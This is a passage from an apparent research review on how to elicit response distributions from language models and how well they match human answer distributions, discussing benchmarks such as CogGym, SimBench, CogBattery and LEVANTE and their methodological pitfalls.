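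*A Rose by Any Other Name* bases its estimates on real people's labels, but the estimates still depend on how the model generalises from four people to 100. To check a model's estimates, researchers could collect about 100 human answers for each question in a random sample from the benchmark, then see whether the models being tested rank in the same order against these answers as against the estimates.

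## How to obtain a response distribution from a model

Researchers get a response distribution from people by asking each participant once and counting the answers. A model is a single system that they can question repeatedly, so they have to decide what counts as its distribution. There are four main methods, and the same model can appear close to the human distribution under one method and far from it under another.

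### Four routes

An evaluator can ask the model a question once and read the probability of each option's letter. This is the same as the multiple-choice formulation described earlier, except that the evaluator keeps all the probabilities instead of only the highest. For the question about Robin's missed flight, suppose the probabilities are 80% for A, 10% for B and 4% for C, with the other 6% on tokens that aren't answers. Dividing each letter's probability by 94% gives the distribution (0.85, 0.11, 0.04). *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that researchers can only approximate such a distribution for a person, by asking repeatedly and counting the answers.

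Reading a distribution from the model's token probabilities works best when every answer is a single token and the developer reveals those probabilities. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* needed a distribution over 300 destination airports, whose three-letter codes can take several tokens each. Computing one distribution this way would have taken 300 to 900 passes through the model. Most commercial interfaces also return probabilities for only the most likely tokens.

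With repeated sampling, the evaluator asks the model the same question many times, each time in a new conversation. If the model chooses A in 85 of 100 runs, A's share of the distribution is 85%. For a model that answers immediately at a temperature of 1, these shares approximate the token probabilities, with the same sampling error as a survey of 100 people. Both methods measure how much the model's own answer varies.

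To obtain a verbalised distribution, the evaluator asks the model to estimate what percentage of a group of people would choose each option. The written percentages measure the model's prediction about people and may not match its own token probabilities. *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) cites Hu and Levy, who found that a model's written judgments about language differ systematically from the probabilities it assigns to the language itself.

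The last method is to describe one person at a time, ask the model how that person would answer, and combine the results. *Beyond Averages* (2026) used 52 profiles of survey respondents to simulate purchases under 12 promotions. It ran each combination five times, producing 3,120 answers per model and prompt type. In the versions with reasoning, the model reasoned about each respondent once per run, and the researchers reused that text for all 12 promotions to keep the simulated shopper consistent. This resembles Ying and colleagues' proposal to simulate one consistent person at a time.

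A model can predict individuals' answers accurately and still get the distribution of answers wrong. Suppose 60% of people with a certain profile agree with a statement and 40% disagree. A model that always answers "agree" is correct for 60% of them, but its simulated population is unanimous. A model that answers "agree" in a random 60% of runs reproduces the split, but is correct for only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of individuals.

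*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie et al., 2026) found a similar trade-off in economic games and personality surveys. Most of its tasks gave the model some information about a person, such as age or earlier answers. The leading general-purpose models reproduced only 53–70% of the standard deviation of human responses. Centaur, a Llama model trained on data from psychology experiments, reproduced 93%. It ranked second of 20 models at matching populations but 18th at predicting individuals.

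### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The probability of answer A then depends on every chain the model might have written:

P(A | question) = sum over possible chains r of P(r | question) × P(A | question, r)

An evaluator can't list every possible chain of reasoning. If the evaluator reads the letters' probabilities before the reasoning starts, the probabilities describe the answer the model would have given without reasoning. If they are read after one chain, they apply only to that chain, and a chain that concludes A will usually make A almost certain. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use token probabilities, partly for this reason and partly because most leading reasoning models don't reveal them. Repeated sampling avoids the problem because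 each run produces a new chain and then an answer.

In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) read the answer probabilities of seven open-weight models before and after the models reasoned about ChaosNLI items. Reasoning usually brought the distribution somewhat closer to the human one, even when it made the top answer less accurate. For a Qwen model on the MNLI items, the JS divergence fell from 0.093 to 0.080 while accuracy fell from 69% to 64%.

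The researchers then gave each model chains that other models had written. On the MNLI items, the choice of chain explained 99% of the variation in accuracy, but the choice of model reading it explained 83% of the variation in divergence. The chain therefore largely determined the top answer, while the division of the remaining probability depended mostly on the model. The choice of chain explained 38% of the variation in accuracy when the models had read 80% of the chain, and almost all of it when they had reached the end. Token probabilities from a reasoning model therefore depend heavily on when the evaluator measures them.

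### How much the route changes the score

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compares several ways to obtain a response distribution on the same questions. The questions came from American and international opinion surveys and a new survey in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read certain books. The prompt named a group, such as Democrats, and in one version also gave that group's real answers to up to five other questions. For sampling, the model wrote 30 answers in a row, as a string of letters, instead of answering in separate conversations. The table gives the average total variation distance from the group's real answers, so lower is better.

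| Model | Token probabilities | 30 answers in a row | Verbalised distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Claude Opus | | 0.325 | 0.226 |
| Claude Haiku | | 0.309 | 0.254 |

A uniform distribution over the options would score 0.363, better than any model's token probabilities. GPT-4 was the worst of the three models tested when measured by token probabilities, but almost level with the best when measured by verbalised distributions.

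Verbalised distributions outperform strings of 30 answers partly because a written percentage has no sampling error. Meister and colleagues calculated that even 30 random draws from the correct distribution would be 0.115 away from it on average.

A simpler test showed that lack of knowledge doesn't explain the poor token probabilities. The researchers told a model the chance that a biased coin would land heads, then asked it to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were often far from the stated chance. The model came much closer when it wrote out a string of 30 flips or gave the chances as percentages.

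These models are now old, but Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer ones. Most general-purpose models predicted a population better when they stated its distribution than when the researchers combined many simulated answers. For first moves in economic games, Gemini 3.1 Pro's earth mover's distance from people, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 21.3 with simulated answers and 5.4 with a stated distribution. Centaur's distance instead rose from 16.9 to 32.3. Across all nine tasks, Centaur ranked second with simulated answers and last with stated distributions, so the choice of method can determine which model looks most human-like.

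CogGym, the collection of psychology experiments, also uses the verbalised route to obtain distributions. Wu and colleagues give the model the original instructions and materials, then tell it to estimate how a group of human participants would respond, rather than answer as one participant. For a multiple-choice question, the model gives a probability for every option. For a slider, it lists possible values with a probability for each. The standard prompt includes no information about who the participants were, and it keeps an opening line telling the model that it is a participant itself.

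Wu and colleagues chose this method because the models' repeated answers varied too little. At a temperature of 1, GPT-5.2's answers had 72% of the variability found among people, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 38%, Gemma 4's 14% and Claude Opus's 10%. The table compares the two methods for Gemini 3.1 Pro, using CogGym's divergence measure.

| Type of experiment | Median divergence, sampled | Median divergence, verbalised | Experiments where sampling was further from people |
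|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.29 | 0.11 | 91% |
| Image | 0.29 | 0.14 | 88% |
| Video | 0.34 | 0.23 | 78% |

The sampled distributions came from only ten runs, which puts them at a disadvantage. If people split evenly between two options, ten draws from a perfect model would have an average total variation distance of 0.12 from the human distribution. Wu and colleagues found no improvement when they tested up to 50 runs with Gemma 4, but they measured only how well its average answers tracked people's. A similar test of the divergence would show how much of the gap comes from using ten runs. Chance error can't explain the low variability, though, because ten runs are enough to show that a model keeps giving nearly the same answer.

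### Why sampled answers vary so little

Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, found an extreme case. They added "even" or "only" to statements such as "Mike can bake a cake" and asked how able the person seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5. "Even Mike can bake a cake" suggests that he is not a good baker, whereas "only Mike can bake a cake" implies that he is better than the others. They asked 108 people, and ran Llama 3.3 70B 20 times at a temperature of 1 on each of 60 sentences in four layouts of the scale.

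All 2,400 of the model's ratings for "only" sentences were 5, while people's ratings varied and averaged 4.31. For "even" sentences, the model averaged 1.41 and people averaged 2.07. The model had learned the direction of the effect but exaggerated it, and asking it 20 times added almost no information about the "only" sentences.

Raising the temperature only spreads out the probabilities a model already has, and it does so slowly when one answer dominates. If a model gives one of two answers odds of 999 to 1, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 reduces the odds to √999, or about 32 to 1, so the model would still give that answer 97% of the time. When Brousse and Radpour varied the temperature from 0 to 2 in a follow-up on some of the sentences, the ratings remained highly stable.

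The study above covers one model and one narrow kind of sentence, but Kamath and colleagues found too little variation in eight reasoning models. They collected 25 to 30 human ratings for each of 210 inferences, such as how likely it is that crops perished after a drought, and asked each model for 30 ratings per inference. The models' ratings were almost never as spread out as people's, and Gemini 3's were less spread out on all 210 inferences. Ratings from a new group of people on 30 of the inferences were about as varied as the first group's.

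### Predicting people, varying like people and being unsure

Verbalised distributions are usually closer to people's answers, but researchers disagree about what this means. Wu and colleagues say that sampling and verbalising measure different quantities. They use verbalised distributions to test how well models predict the variation among people. A model's forecast need not match its own answers, just as a pollster can predict that 40% of voters will choose a party without being 40% inclined to vote for it herself.

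Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) object in *Speak vs. Know* that a good forecast may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in use. They asked three models to answer the World Values Survey as a typical person from a given country, and separately to estimate the distribution of that country's answers. On 37% of questions, the answer a model estimated to be most popular was not the one it gave the highest token probability when answering as a typical person. Its forecast score therefore doesn't measure the answers people would get by using it as a simulated respondent.

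A forecast can also score well just because it is spread evenly over the options, if people's answers are too. When Liu and colleagues asked OLMo, an open model, for distributions without naming a country, Mongolia's answers were the second-closest match among 66 countries and regions. OLMo had seen hardly any Mongolian text, but its estimates and Mongolians' answers were both spread almost evenly. Across six models and three other sets of survey questions, the average entropy was 0.85 for verbalised distributions, 0.75 for people's answers and 0.32 for token probabilities, on a scale where 1 is a completely even spread. Evaluators should therefore check whether a model's estimates become more or less even when people's answers do.

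Liu and colleagues propose a weighted average of the token probabilities and the verbalised distribution. In their tests, this raised agreement with the model's own top answer from 72% to 96% of questions, but it also increased the total variation distance from people's responses from 0.288 to 0.338. The average could be useful for simulating a survey, but it is harder to interpret as a test result because it represents neither how the model answers nor what it predicts.

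Variation between runs may not resemble disagreement between people. Brousse and Radpour describe it as noise around one fixed judgment, whereas people differ because they interpret sentences differently. On one CogGym question, a model's runs instead split between two kinds of answer. Fred says his new laptop cost $51, and participants give the probability of each of ten prices. People put only about 19% on $51, presumably because some took Fred to be joking or speaking loosely. Claude Opus 4.7 put 90–95% on $51 in five of ten runs and gave every price the same value in the other five. Averaging the ten runs would give about 50% on $51, which looks like moderate doubt, but no single run expressed it.

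To test whether a model is uncertain in the way an individual person is, researchers must also ask it for its own rating of how likely each option is. Kamath and colleagues asked both models and people for this kind of rating. The models rarely chose values near the middle of the scale, while people often did. A benchmark that uses these ratings could compare each run's rating with individual people's ratings, and separately compare the spread across runs with the spread across people.

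The human baseline also has to match the method used to obtain the model's distribution. CogGym compares a model's forecast with the agreement between two halves of the participants, who gave their own answers rather than forecasting other people's. Meister and colleagues gave people the same forecasting task as the models, covering American opinions and book preferences. The people's estimates were 0.250 away from the real answers, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's. Meister and colleagues don't find GPT-4's smaller error reassuring, since people are known to be poor at guessing their political opponents' opinions, and nobody would base a survey on such guesses.

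Descriptions of people can make a model's guesses worse. When Meister and colleagues told models only that they were simulating Democrats, 25% of the simulated answers about reading a given book were "very likely", compared with 12% of real Democrats' answers. Showing the models real answers about similar books greatly reduced the error.

### Fitting a model to human answers

Researchers can also use human answers to correct a model's response distribution. The simplest correction changes only the temperature applied to the model's token probabilities. In Meister and colleagues' tests, this reduced the distance between the model's distribution and the human one from 0.550 to 0.273 for GPT-4, but only from 0.495 to 0.469 for Llama 3.

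In *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues instead retrained two open-weight models to act as judges whose ratings follow the human distribution. Their training objective combines two terms:

loss = w × KL(people to model) + (1 − w) × cross-entropy with the majority label

The first term rewards matching people's shares, and the second keeps training stable. Many items had only about five annotations, so the observed shares were uncertain. At each step, the procedure therefore shifts the human distribution slightly in the direction that most worsens the model's fit, then trains on the shifted version. This is meant to make the model match any distribution that could plausibly have produced the few annotations. On held-out items, the retrained judges matched human distributions more closely than the original models, versions trained only on majority labels, and GPT-4o did.

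Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, leave the judge's own parameters unchanged. As a model processes an item, each of its layers produces a vector of numbers. They adjust this vector at one layer:

new vector = h + s × V × a(x)

Here h is the original vector, V is a small set of directions, a(x) is how far to move in each direction for item x, and s is the overall strength. A small added component, trained on individual human ratings, predicts a(x) from h and the judge's initial scores. The rest of the model then processes the new vector as usual. The method needs no human ratings for new items.

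Across 14 benchmarks, this reduced the average JS distance between Qwen2.5-7B and people from 0.565 to 0.352. The best method that only transformed the judge's output probabilities achieved 88% of that reduction, reaching 0.377. Much of the original error apparently came from general rating biases, such as overconfidence, that a correction to the output can fix. Lyu and colleagues also tried a version of Chen, Zhang and colleagues' training that adjusts only small matrices added to the model. It matched people more closely than their own method but trained about 88 times as many parameters.

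Lyu and colleagues tested on items that they had not used for training, so the improvement is not just memorization. But a fitted model can improve without learning which questions divide people. Suppose people split 90–10 on half the questions and 50–50 on the other half. A model that is always certain of the majority's answer has an average total variation distance of 0.30. If fitting teaches it to answer 70–30 every time, the distance falls to 0.20, although the model still treats all the questions alike. A benchmark that accepts fitted models should therefore include a baseline that averages the human distributions across questions and gives that same average for every question.

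The result also describes a combination of the model and the human data, so it can't show that the original model was human-like. It can show that the combination predicts new cases, which is more impressive the more they differ from the cases in the human data. Huang and colleagues trained two models on about 649,000 examples of human behaviour and research findings. The models' scores for matching populations improved by 46–63%, but their scores for predicting individuals improved by only 4–12%. The test used new people, but most of its games and survey questions had already appeared in the training data.

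CogGym is a harder test for Centaur because it uses a different collection of psychology experiments from the one Centaur was trained on. On CogGym's text experiments, Centaur's average responses had an R² of 0.42 with people's, compared with 0.48 for the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B. The comparison isn't perfect, since Centaur started from a version that had not been trained to follow instructions. But training on human answers did not give Centaur an advantage over the instruction-tuned model on these new experiments.

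## What the comparisons show about recent models

Wu and colleagues tested Centaur and 49 other models on CogGym and published the results in September 2026. More than 30 laboratories contributed CogGym's 258 experiments, which come from 100 papers. The experiments use text (91), images (82) or video (85). Participants judge, for example, who is to blame for a bad outcome, what a character knows or how objects will behave.

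A researcher who turns a psychology study into a prompt can easily drop an instruction or change a scale, so the model answers a different question from the one people answered. To prevent this, Wu and colleagues describe each experiment in a standard set of files containing the instructions, stimuli, response options and original human answers. Software turns these files into a web page for people and a prompt for models. An AI agent drafts the files, and a researcher compares the result with the original experiment and sends back corrections. Converting one experiment takes about an hour. The team also asked the original studies' authors to look for differences that might affect people's behaviour.

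CogGym's R² measures how well a model's average answers track people's, while its divergence compares the spread of answers the model predicts with the actual spread.

### How close the best models come

For each type of experiment, the table shows the best model's score, the human reference, and the score of a baseline that ignores the question. The share of the gap closed is the best model's improvement over the baseline divided by the distance from the baseline to the human reference. For text divergence, this is (0.28 − 0.10) / (0.28 − 0.05), or 78%.

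| | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R² (higher is better)** | | | |
| Random answers | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Best model | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Human reference | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Share of gap closed | 60% | 59% | 45% |
| **Divergence (lower is better)** | | | |
| Uniform guess | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Best model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Human reference | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
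| Share of gap closed | 78% | 58% | 18% |

The best models forecast the spread of people's answers fairly well on text, but only slightly better than an uninformed guess on video. Only Gemini and Qwen models have video scores, so another developer's model might have done better.

The best R² on video, 0.43, is probably too high. Wu and colleagues also report R² for the 179 experiments with enough individual answers to estimate the human reference reliably. On this subset, Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 0.59 on text and fell slightly to 0.53 on images, but it scored only 0.23 on video. If the 0.43 covers all 85 video experiments and the 0.23 covers the 62 in the subset, Gemini must have averaged about 0.97 on the other 23, which is above the human reference of 0.92. Some of those 23 may have very few items, which can inflate R² because a straight line fits any two points perfectly. The 0.23 is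 the better guide because the human reference comes from almost the same experiments. That score closes 22% of the gap, similar to the 18% for divergence.

Models can also rank differently on the two scores. On images, the model with the lowest divergence, 0.15, had an R² of only 0.34, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro had an R² of 0.58 and a divergence of 0.17. Newer models do not always match human responses more closely. On text, GPT-4o had an R² of 0.52 and GPT-5.2 had 0.51, though GPT-5.2 did much better on images (0.47 compared with 0.30).

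### Whether the gap is real

A model could score badly because the original human data were unreliable or because the experiment was converted incorrectly. Wu and colleagues checked for these problems by choosing 15 experiments at random and giving the converted versions to 521 new participants. The new participants' average answers had an R² of 0.84 with the original participants' averages, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini was closer to the original participants than the new participants were in only three of the 15 experiments.

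The largest gaps were in video experiments. In one, the new participants scored 0.92 and Gemini 0.21, and in another they scored 0.82 and Gemini 0.15. A faulty conversion can't explain these gaps, because the new participants saw the converted version too. But in a third video experiment, Gemini outscored them, 0.90 to 0.81.

Models may also have read the original papers during training. To test this, the team showed models the materials from 175 experiments, without internet access, and asked which paper each came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 and Claude Opus 4.7 for five. Models did not fit people's answers significantly better on experiments where they came closer to the right title. For Gemini the correlation was 0.11, which is too small to detect reliably with this many experiments, so a slight advantage remains possible. A model might also have absorbed a paper's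 results without being able to recall its title. Either effect would make the models look more like people, so neither can explain the gap between them.

### Questions on which people and models part

Wu and colleagues looked for questions on which Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 disagreed with a clear human consensus. They chose extreme cases, so their examples illustrate what can go wrong but not how often it does.

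In the number game, an unknown program has produced 15, 39 and 35, and participants judge whether it is likely to produce 41. Only two of eleven people (18%) said yes, while all three models said yes in every run because 41 is odd like the others. People may have been weighing the rule "odd numbers" against the idea that the program prefers numbers in the teens and thirties. With so few participants, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 52%, but even 52% would be far from the models' unanimity. An answer key of "yes" would give the models full marks and hide that most people were more cautious, while a key of "no" would give the models zero for an answer that the question doesn't rule out.

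Gemini and GPT-5.2 showed the same kind of certainty on the question about Fred's laptop, described earlier. People spread most of their probability over other prices, such as $50, $500 and $1,000, but Gemini put 100% on the stated $51 in every run, and GPT-5.2 put about 80% on it on average. An answer key that listed only $51 would give Gemini the highest score, and that score wouldn't show that Gemini had given no probability to the readings most people considered.

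A single answer key would sometimes catch the problem. In an image experiment, participants see an object under a cloth and choose which of two uncovered objects it is. Of 29 people, 97% correctly chose a bicycle. Gemini and GPT-5.2 chose a table in every run, and Claude did in nine of ten. The models described the outline of the cloth as if it were the object, whereas people account for how cloth settles. The distribution of human responses adds little to an answer key here, because nearly everyone agrees and the answer is a matter of fact.

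In another image, pirates walk straight to the place where they dig, passing close to a map without picking it up. People inferred that the pirates already knew where the treasure was, rating their knowledge 82 out of 100 on average. Claude averaged 28 and GPT-5.2 averaged 36. Gemini's ratings were 80–85 in the runs where it interpreted the scene correctly and 20–30 in the others, so its mean would suggest a moderate rating that it never gave.

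### Whether models differ because they reason better

Wu and colleagues reject the idea that models differ from people because they make fewer mistakes, but they tested this directly on only the 11 experiments whose papers reported accuracy, about 4% of the collection. People were right 79% of the time on these experiments, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 73% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, though with 11 experiments even a fairly large difference might not be.

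Gemini also resembled people more in experiments where it was more accurate relative to them, with a correlation of 0.72 and a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.93. This suggests that Gemini's failures make it less like people, as the cloth example shows directly. But the relationship could reverse once a model becomes more accurate than people. On the everyday-reasoning questions about soup and compass directions, the most accurate models' errors were less human-like than those of weaker models.

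Their other argument is that most of the remaining questions have no right answer, so no model can be superhuman at them. This is convincing for questions about blame or moral permissibility. It is less convincing for the number game, where someone could argue that the models are right to apply the simplest rule. The evidence against superhuman skill is therefore good for images, where researchers can see the models misdescribe the scene, but weak for text.

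### Whether larger models are closer to people

Among CogGym's open-weight models, larger ones fitted people's average responses better. R² on text rose from 0.08 for Qwen3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters to 0.30 with 4 billion and 0.49 with 35 billion. Across open-weight models, the correlation between R² and the logarithm of model size was about 0.8 for text and video and slightly lower for images. After Wu and colleagues controlled for size, a later release date made no significant difference to R² on text or images, and only a small one on video. Over two years, CogGym scores rose much more slowly than scores on mathematics, science and coding benchmarks.

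Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, found a similar trend with older models. They combined 20 collections of human answers, including opinion surveys, economic choices, moral dilemmas and ChaosNLI, with participants from more than 130 countries. They then asked 45 models to predict the share of people who chose each option. Their score compares a model's total variation distance from people with that of a uniform guess:

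score = 100 × (1 − TVD(people, model) / TVD(people, uniform guess))

A perfect prediction scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0. In the earlier example, where people split (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the uniform guess is 0.267 away from the human distribution. Model B, which answered (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), would score 62.5. Model A, which put all its probability on the majority's choice, would score −50 even though that choice matches the answer key. In practice, SimBench averages the denominator, which is the uniform guess's distance from the human distribution, over each collection, because it would be zero on any question where people split evenly.

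The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Ten models scored below 0, which is worse than a uniform guess. Each doubling of model size added about the same number of points. More reasoning before the answer made little difference, raising o4-mini's score from 27.8 to 29.0 and lowering Claude's from 40.8 to 39.5.

CogGym's 78% for text can't be compared directly with SimBench's 40.8, because SimBench measures progress towards a perfect match and CogGym measures progress towards a human reference. On SimBench's basis, CogGym's best text forecasts would score about 64. The two benchmarks also use different questions and distance measures, so the remaining gap between 64 and 40.8 doesn't measure how much models have improved.

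Models were better at predicting stated opinions than choices between gambles or in moral dilemmas. Most of the best models did very badly, often worse than a uniform guess, on questions about manipulative attitudes, belief in conspiracies and how funny jokes are. Hu and colleagues suggest that training models to give acceptable answers makes them worse at predicting people who hold unusual or unpopular views. On questions chosen because groups answered them differently, models also predicted a specific group's answers less well than the whole population's. The drop was largest, at about 10 points, for groups defined by religious practice.

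Model size helps less with some kinds of human-likeness. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 standard psychological tasks. On seven tasks, more than 70% of models were over one standard deviation of human performance away from the human average. Larger models generally performed better, but they were not consistently closer to people, partly because a model can improve until it passes them. In a task where participants press for one colour and hold back for another, people pressed wrongly on 21% of the trials where they should have held back, while the nine largest models never did.

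### Larger models on contested content

Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, tested whether larger models keep their lead when people disagree. They used 300 posts about the 2024 state election in Saxony that TikTok had removed. Annotators had answered five questions about each post and largely agreed on whether it was political and whether it concerned Saxony, so the researchers scored models against the majority answer on those two questions. On the other three, including whether a post was intolerant, they compared the share of yes answers across five model runs with the share among annotators.

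| Model | Political, F1 (higher is better) | About Saxony, F1 (higher is better) | Intolerant, Brier (lower is better) | Meant to amuse, Brier (lower is better) | Thought-provoking, Brier (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

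The F1 score combines the share of a model's flags that were correct with the share of relevant posts it flagged. The largest Qwen model scored far higher than the middle-sized one on the agreed questions, but it scored lower on intolerance and only slightly higher on the two questions about entertainment. The largest Gemma model was about level with the middle-sized one on the agreed questions and did worse on two of the three contested ones. Ruiz and colleagues write that larger models often do worse than medium-sized ones when disagreement is high. Their data support this for Gemma, but for Qwen only on intolerance.

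The Brier scores also look poor in absolute terms. Ruiz and colleagues describe the score as the mean squared error between the model's share of yes answers and people's. On that definition, a model that answered yes half the time on every question would score 0.25 at worst, so the larger Gemma's scores of 0.31 and 0.37 are worse than uninformed guessing. A single answer key would have given the two Gemma models nearly equal marks on the agreed questions and hidden that one was much further from people on intolerance. Someone choosing a model to moderate content would want to know this. However, one collection and two model families are a narrow basis for a general rule about size.

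### The right effect with the wrong errors

A model can show an effect that psychologists find in people, such as doing worse when two pieces of information conflict, and still make quite different mistakes. In one of CogBattery's tasks, letters appear one after another, and the participant says whether the current letter matches the one two places back. In the sequence G, V, G, the last letter is a match. Some letters are lures, which match a recent letter that isn't two places back. Like people, the models wrongly accepted lures more often than other non-matching letters. But the models also accepted 33% of those other non-matching letters, compared with 7% for people.

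The Stroop task shows a similar difference. People see a colour word printed in coloured ink, such as "red" in blue, and have to name the ink colour. The models received a written colour label in place of the ink. When word and colour conflicted, people's accuracy fell from 98% to 93%, while the models' average fell from 93% to 56%, often because they repeated the word. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the difference between their drop and people's was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

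These tasks have correct answers, so an answer key would mark each response properly, but total accuracy doesn't show what kind of mistakes a model makes. A model that accepts too many letters could get the same score as one that misses too many matches, and both might differ from people. Hou and colleagues therefore recommend reporting errors separately for each condition.

The researchers also compared the confidence of models and people on general-knowledge questions with two options. Models were right 66% of the time and people 72%, but models reported more confidence (86% compared with 79%). To test whether confidence tracked accuracy, the researchers calculated the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. This was 0.71 for people and 0.57 for models, where 0.5 means the ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong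 ones.

In the 41 models that allowed a good comparison, token probabilities scored 0.76, much better than the models' written confidence ratings. The probabilities contained information that the ratings didn't express, so a benchmark of graded belief would give different results depending on which it used.

Wagers were even less informative. In an artificial-grammar task, models could bet low or high on each answer, but 37 of the 54 always made the same bet. Gemma 3 27B was right 87% of the time and always bet low. When Hou and colleagues relabelled the bets A and B and then swapped the letters, 30 of the 51 models they retested chose the same letter at least 90% of the time. Most of the constant betting therefore seems to come from a preference for one label, which a researcher could easily mistake for caution.

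No people took the text versions of CogBattery's tasks. In a memory task, the models could still see the word list and repeated 13.5 of 16 words on the first attempt, compared with 7.2 for people, who had to remember the words, so the difference is weak evidence about memory. CogBattery also used one answer per question at a temperature of 0 and tested no closed models, so its results may not hold for the leading commercial systems.

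### Children's mistakes

*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models that process both images and text with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The six tasks covered mathematics, vocabulary, sentence understanding, reasoning about other people's beliefs, visual patterns and mentally rotating shapes. The researchers compared models with children on which tasks were hard, which questions within a task were hard, and which wrong answers they chose.

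More capable models matched children more closely in which tasks were hard, but two groups of children matched each other more closely still. The match on individual questions was modest. For example, children were relatively better than models at addition but worse at fractions. All the models, including GPT 5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, were near chance on mental rotation.

To compare wrong answers, Tan and colleagues grouped children by ability and calculated the KL divergence from each group's answers to the model's. In mathematics, sentence understanding and reasoning about beliefs, larger models best matched the more able children, while the smallest models best matched the less able ones. In vocabulary and visual patterns, the match depended more on the model. Scoring with an answer key could show that a small model is weak, but not that its mistakes resemble those of less able children,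 because every wrong answer gets 0.

The scoring method may exaggerate this resemblance. Models answered each question at least ten times, and the researchers added 10⁻¹² to every share. This constant is so small that options a model never chooses can dominate the KL divergence. If 10% of children choose such an option, it alone adds about 2.5. A small model that guesses will usually pick every option at least once and avoid this penalty. Less able children also guess more, so the match may partly reflect guessing by both. Computing the total variation distance on the same data would help separate shared misconceptions from shared guessing.

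### Whether models know where people disagree

A model that resembles people should be more uncertain on questions people disagree on. Riedler and colleagues tested this with 225 sentence pairs from SNLI. The first sentence of each pair was originally a photo caption, so they could replace it with the photograph. The same five people judged both versions, rated their confidence from 1 to 6 and explained their answers.

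Photographs did not settle people's disagreements. Disagreement fell on 63 items, rose on 85 and stayed the same on the rest. A picture can supply a missing detail, but it can also show something new that people interpret differently. People were also fairly confident when they split 3–2, averaging about 4.7 out of 6.

All 13 models did worse with photographs than with text. The highest accuracy was 91% on text and 62% on photographs, and the smallest total variation distance from human responses rose from 0.19 to 0.39. Part of the drop came from a different mix of answers, since the text items were mostly neutral and models were especially bad at identifying when a photograph contradicted a sentence. But accuracy still fell by 12 to 42 percentage points when the researchers kept only the items whose photograph people judged neutral.

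The models' uncertainty was weakly related to people's, which was measured using both the disagreement between annotators and their reported lack of confidence. The median correlation was 0.24 for text and 0.15 for photographs. Even models with over 90% accuracy on text were often unsure about different items from the ones that divided people. Scoring against a single answer key would have revealed the drop in accuracy on photographs, but not this mismatch.

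*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly weak relationship for emotions. The researchers took 2,000 Reddit comments that three to five people had each labelled, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral", and asked four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, for 40 answers per comment. The correlation between the entropy of the models' answers and that of people's was 0.20 to 0.24, and the base-2 JS divergence between their answer distributions was 0.45 to 0.59.

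With so few annotators and so many categories, even a model that predicted the true shares exactly would have a divergence well above 0. Noisy labels also lower the correlation, as with the groups of three ChaosNLI annotators discussed earlier. Noise is only part of the explanation, though, because a small RoBERTa model trained on this collection achieved a correlation of 0.47 and a divergence of 0.30. RoBERTa had an advantage because it learned how these annotators use the labels, and its training data may have included some of the test comments.

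Models came closest to people on emotions that writers tend to name outright, such as gratitude and love. They did worst on approval and realisation, which readers often have to infer from context. Inoshita and colleagues also tried correcting the models' answers afterwards. The best correction reduced the divergence by 12–14% for three of the four models, but they remained far behind RoBERTa. Scoring against the most common emotion would hide most of this, since a model can identify that emotion without showing whether the annotators were unanimous.

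Hu and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, may cause misplaced certainty. They compared 13 models before and after tuning. Tuning improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where people agreed, but the benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew. It reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, on a scale where 1 is an even split, and on the most divided questions the tuned models did worse. A test that scored only the majority's answer would have shown the improvement but not the worse predictions on divided questions. The comparison mixes two methods, however, because the untuned models gave token probabilities and the tuned ones wrote percentages.

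### Results for newer models

CogGym's newest models date from April 2026. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026), published in November, includes three newer models: GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The researchers had each model simulate 4,277 participants in 15 social science studies and compared the results with those of the real experiments.

They measured the size of each experimental effect with Cohen's d:

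d = difference between the two groups' averages / standard deviation within the groups

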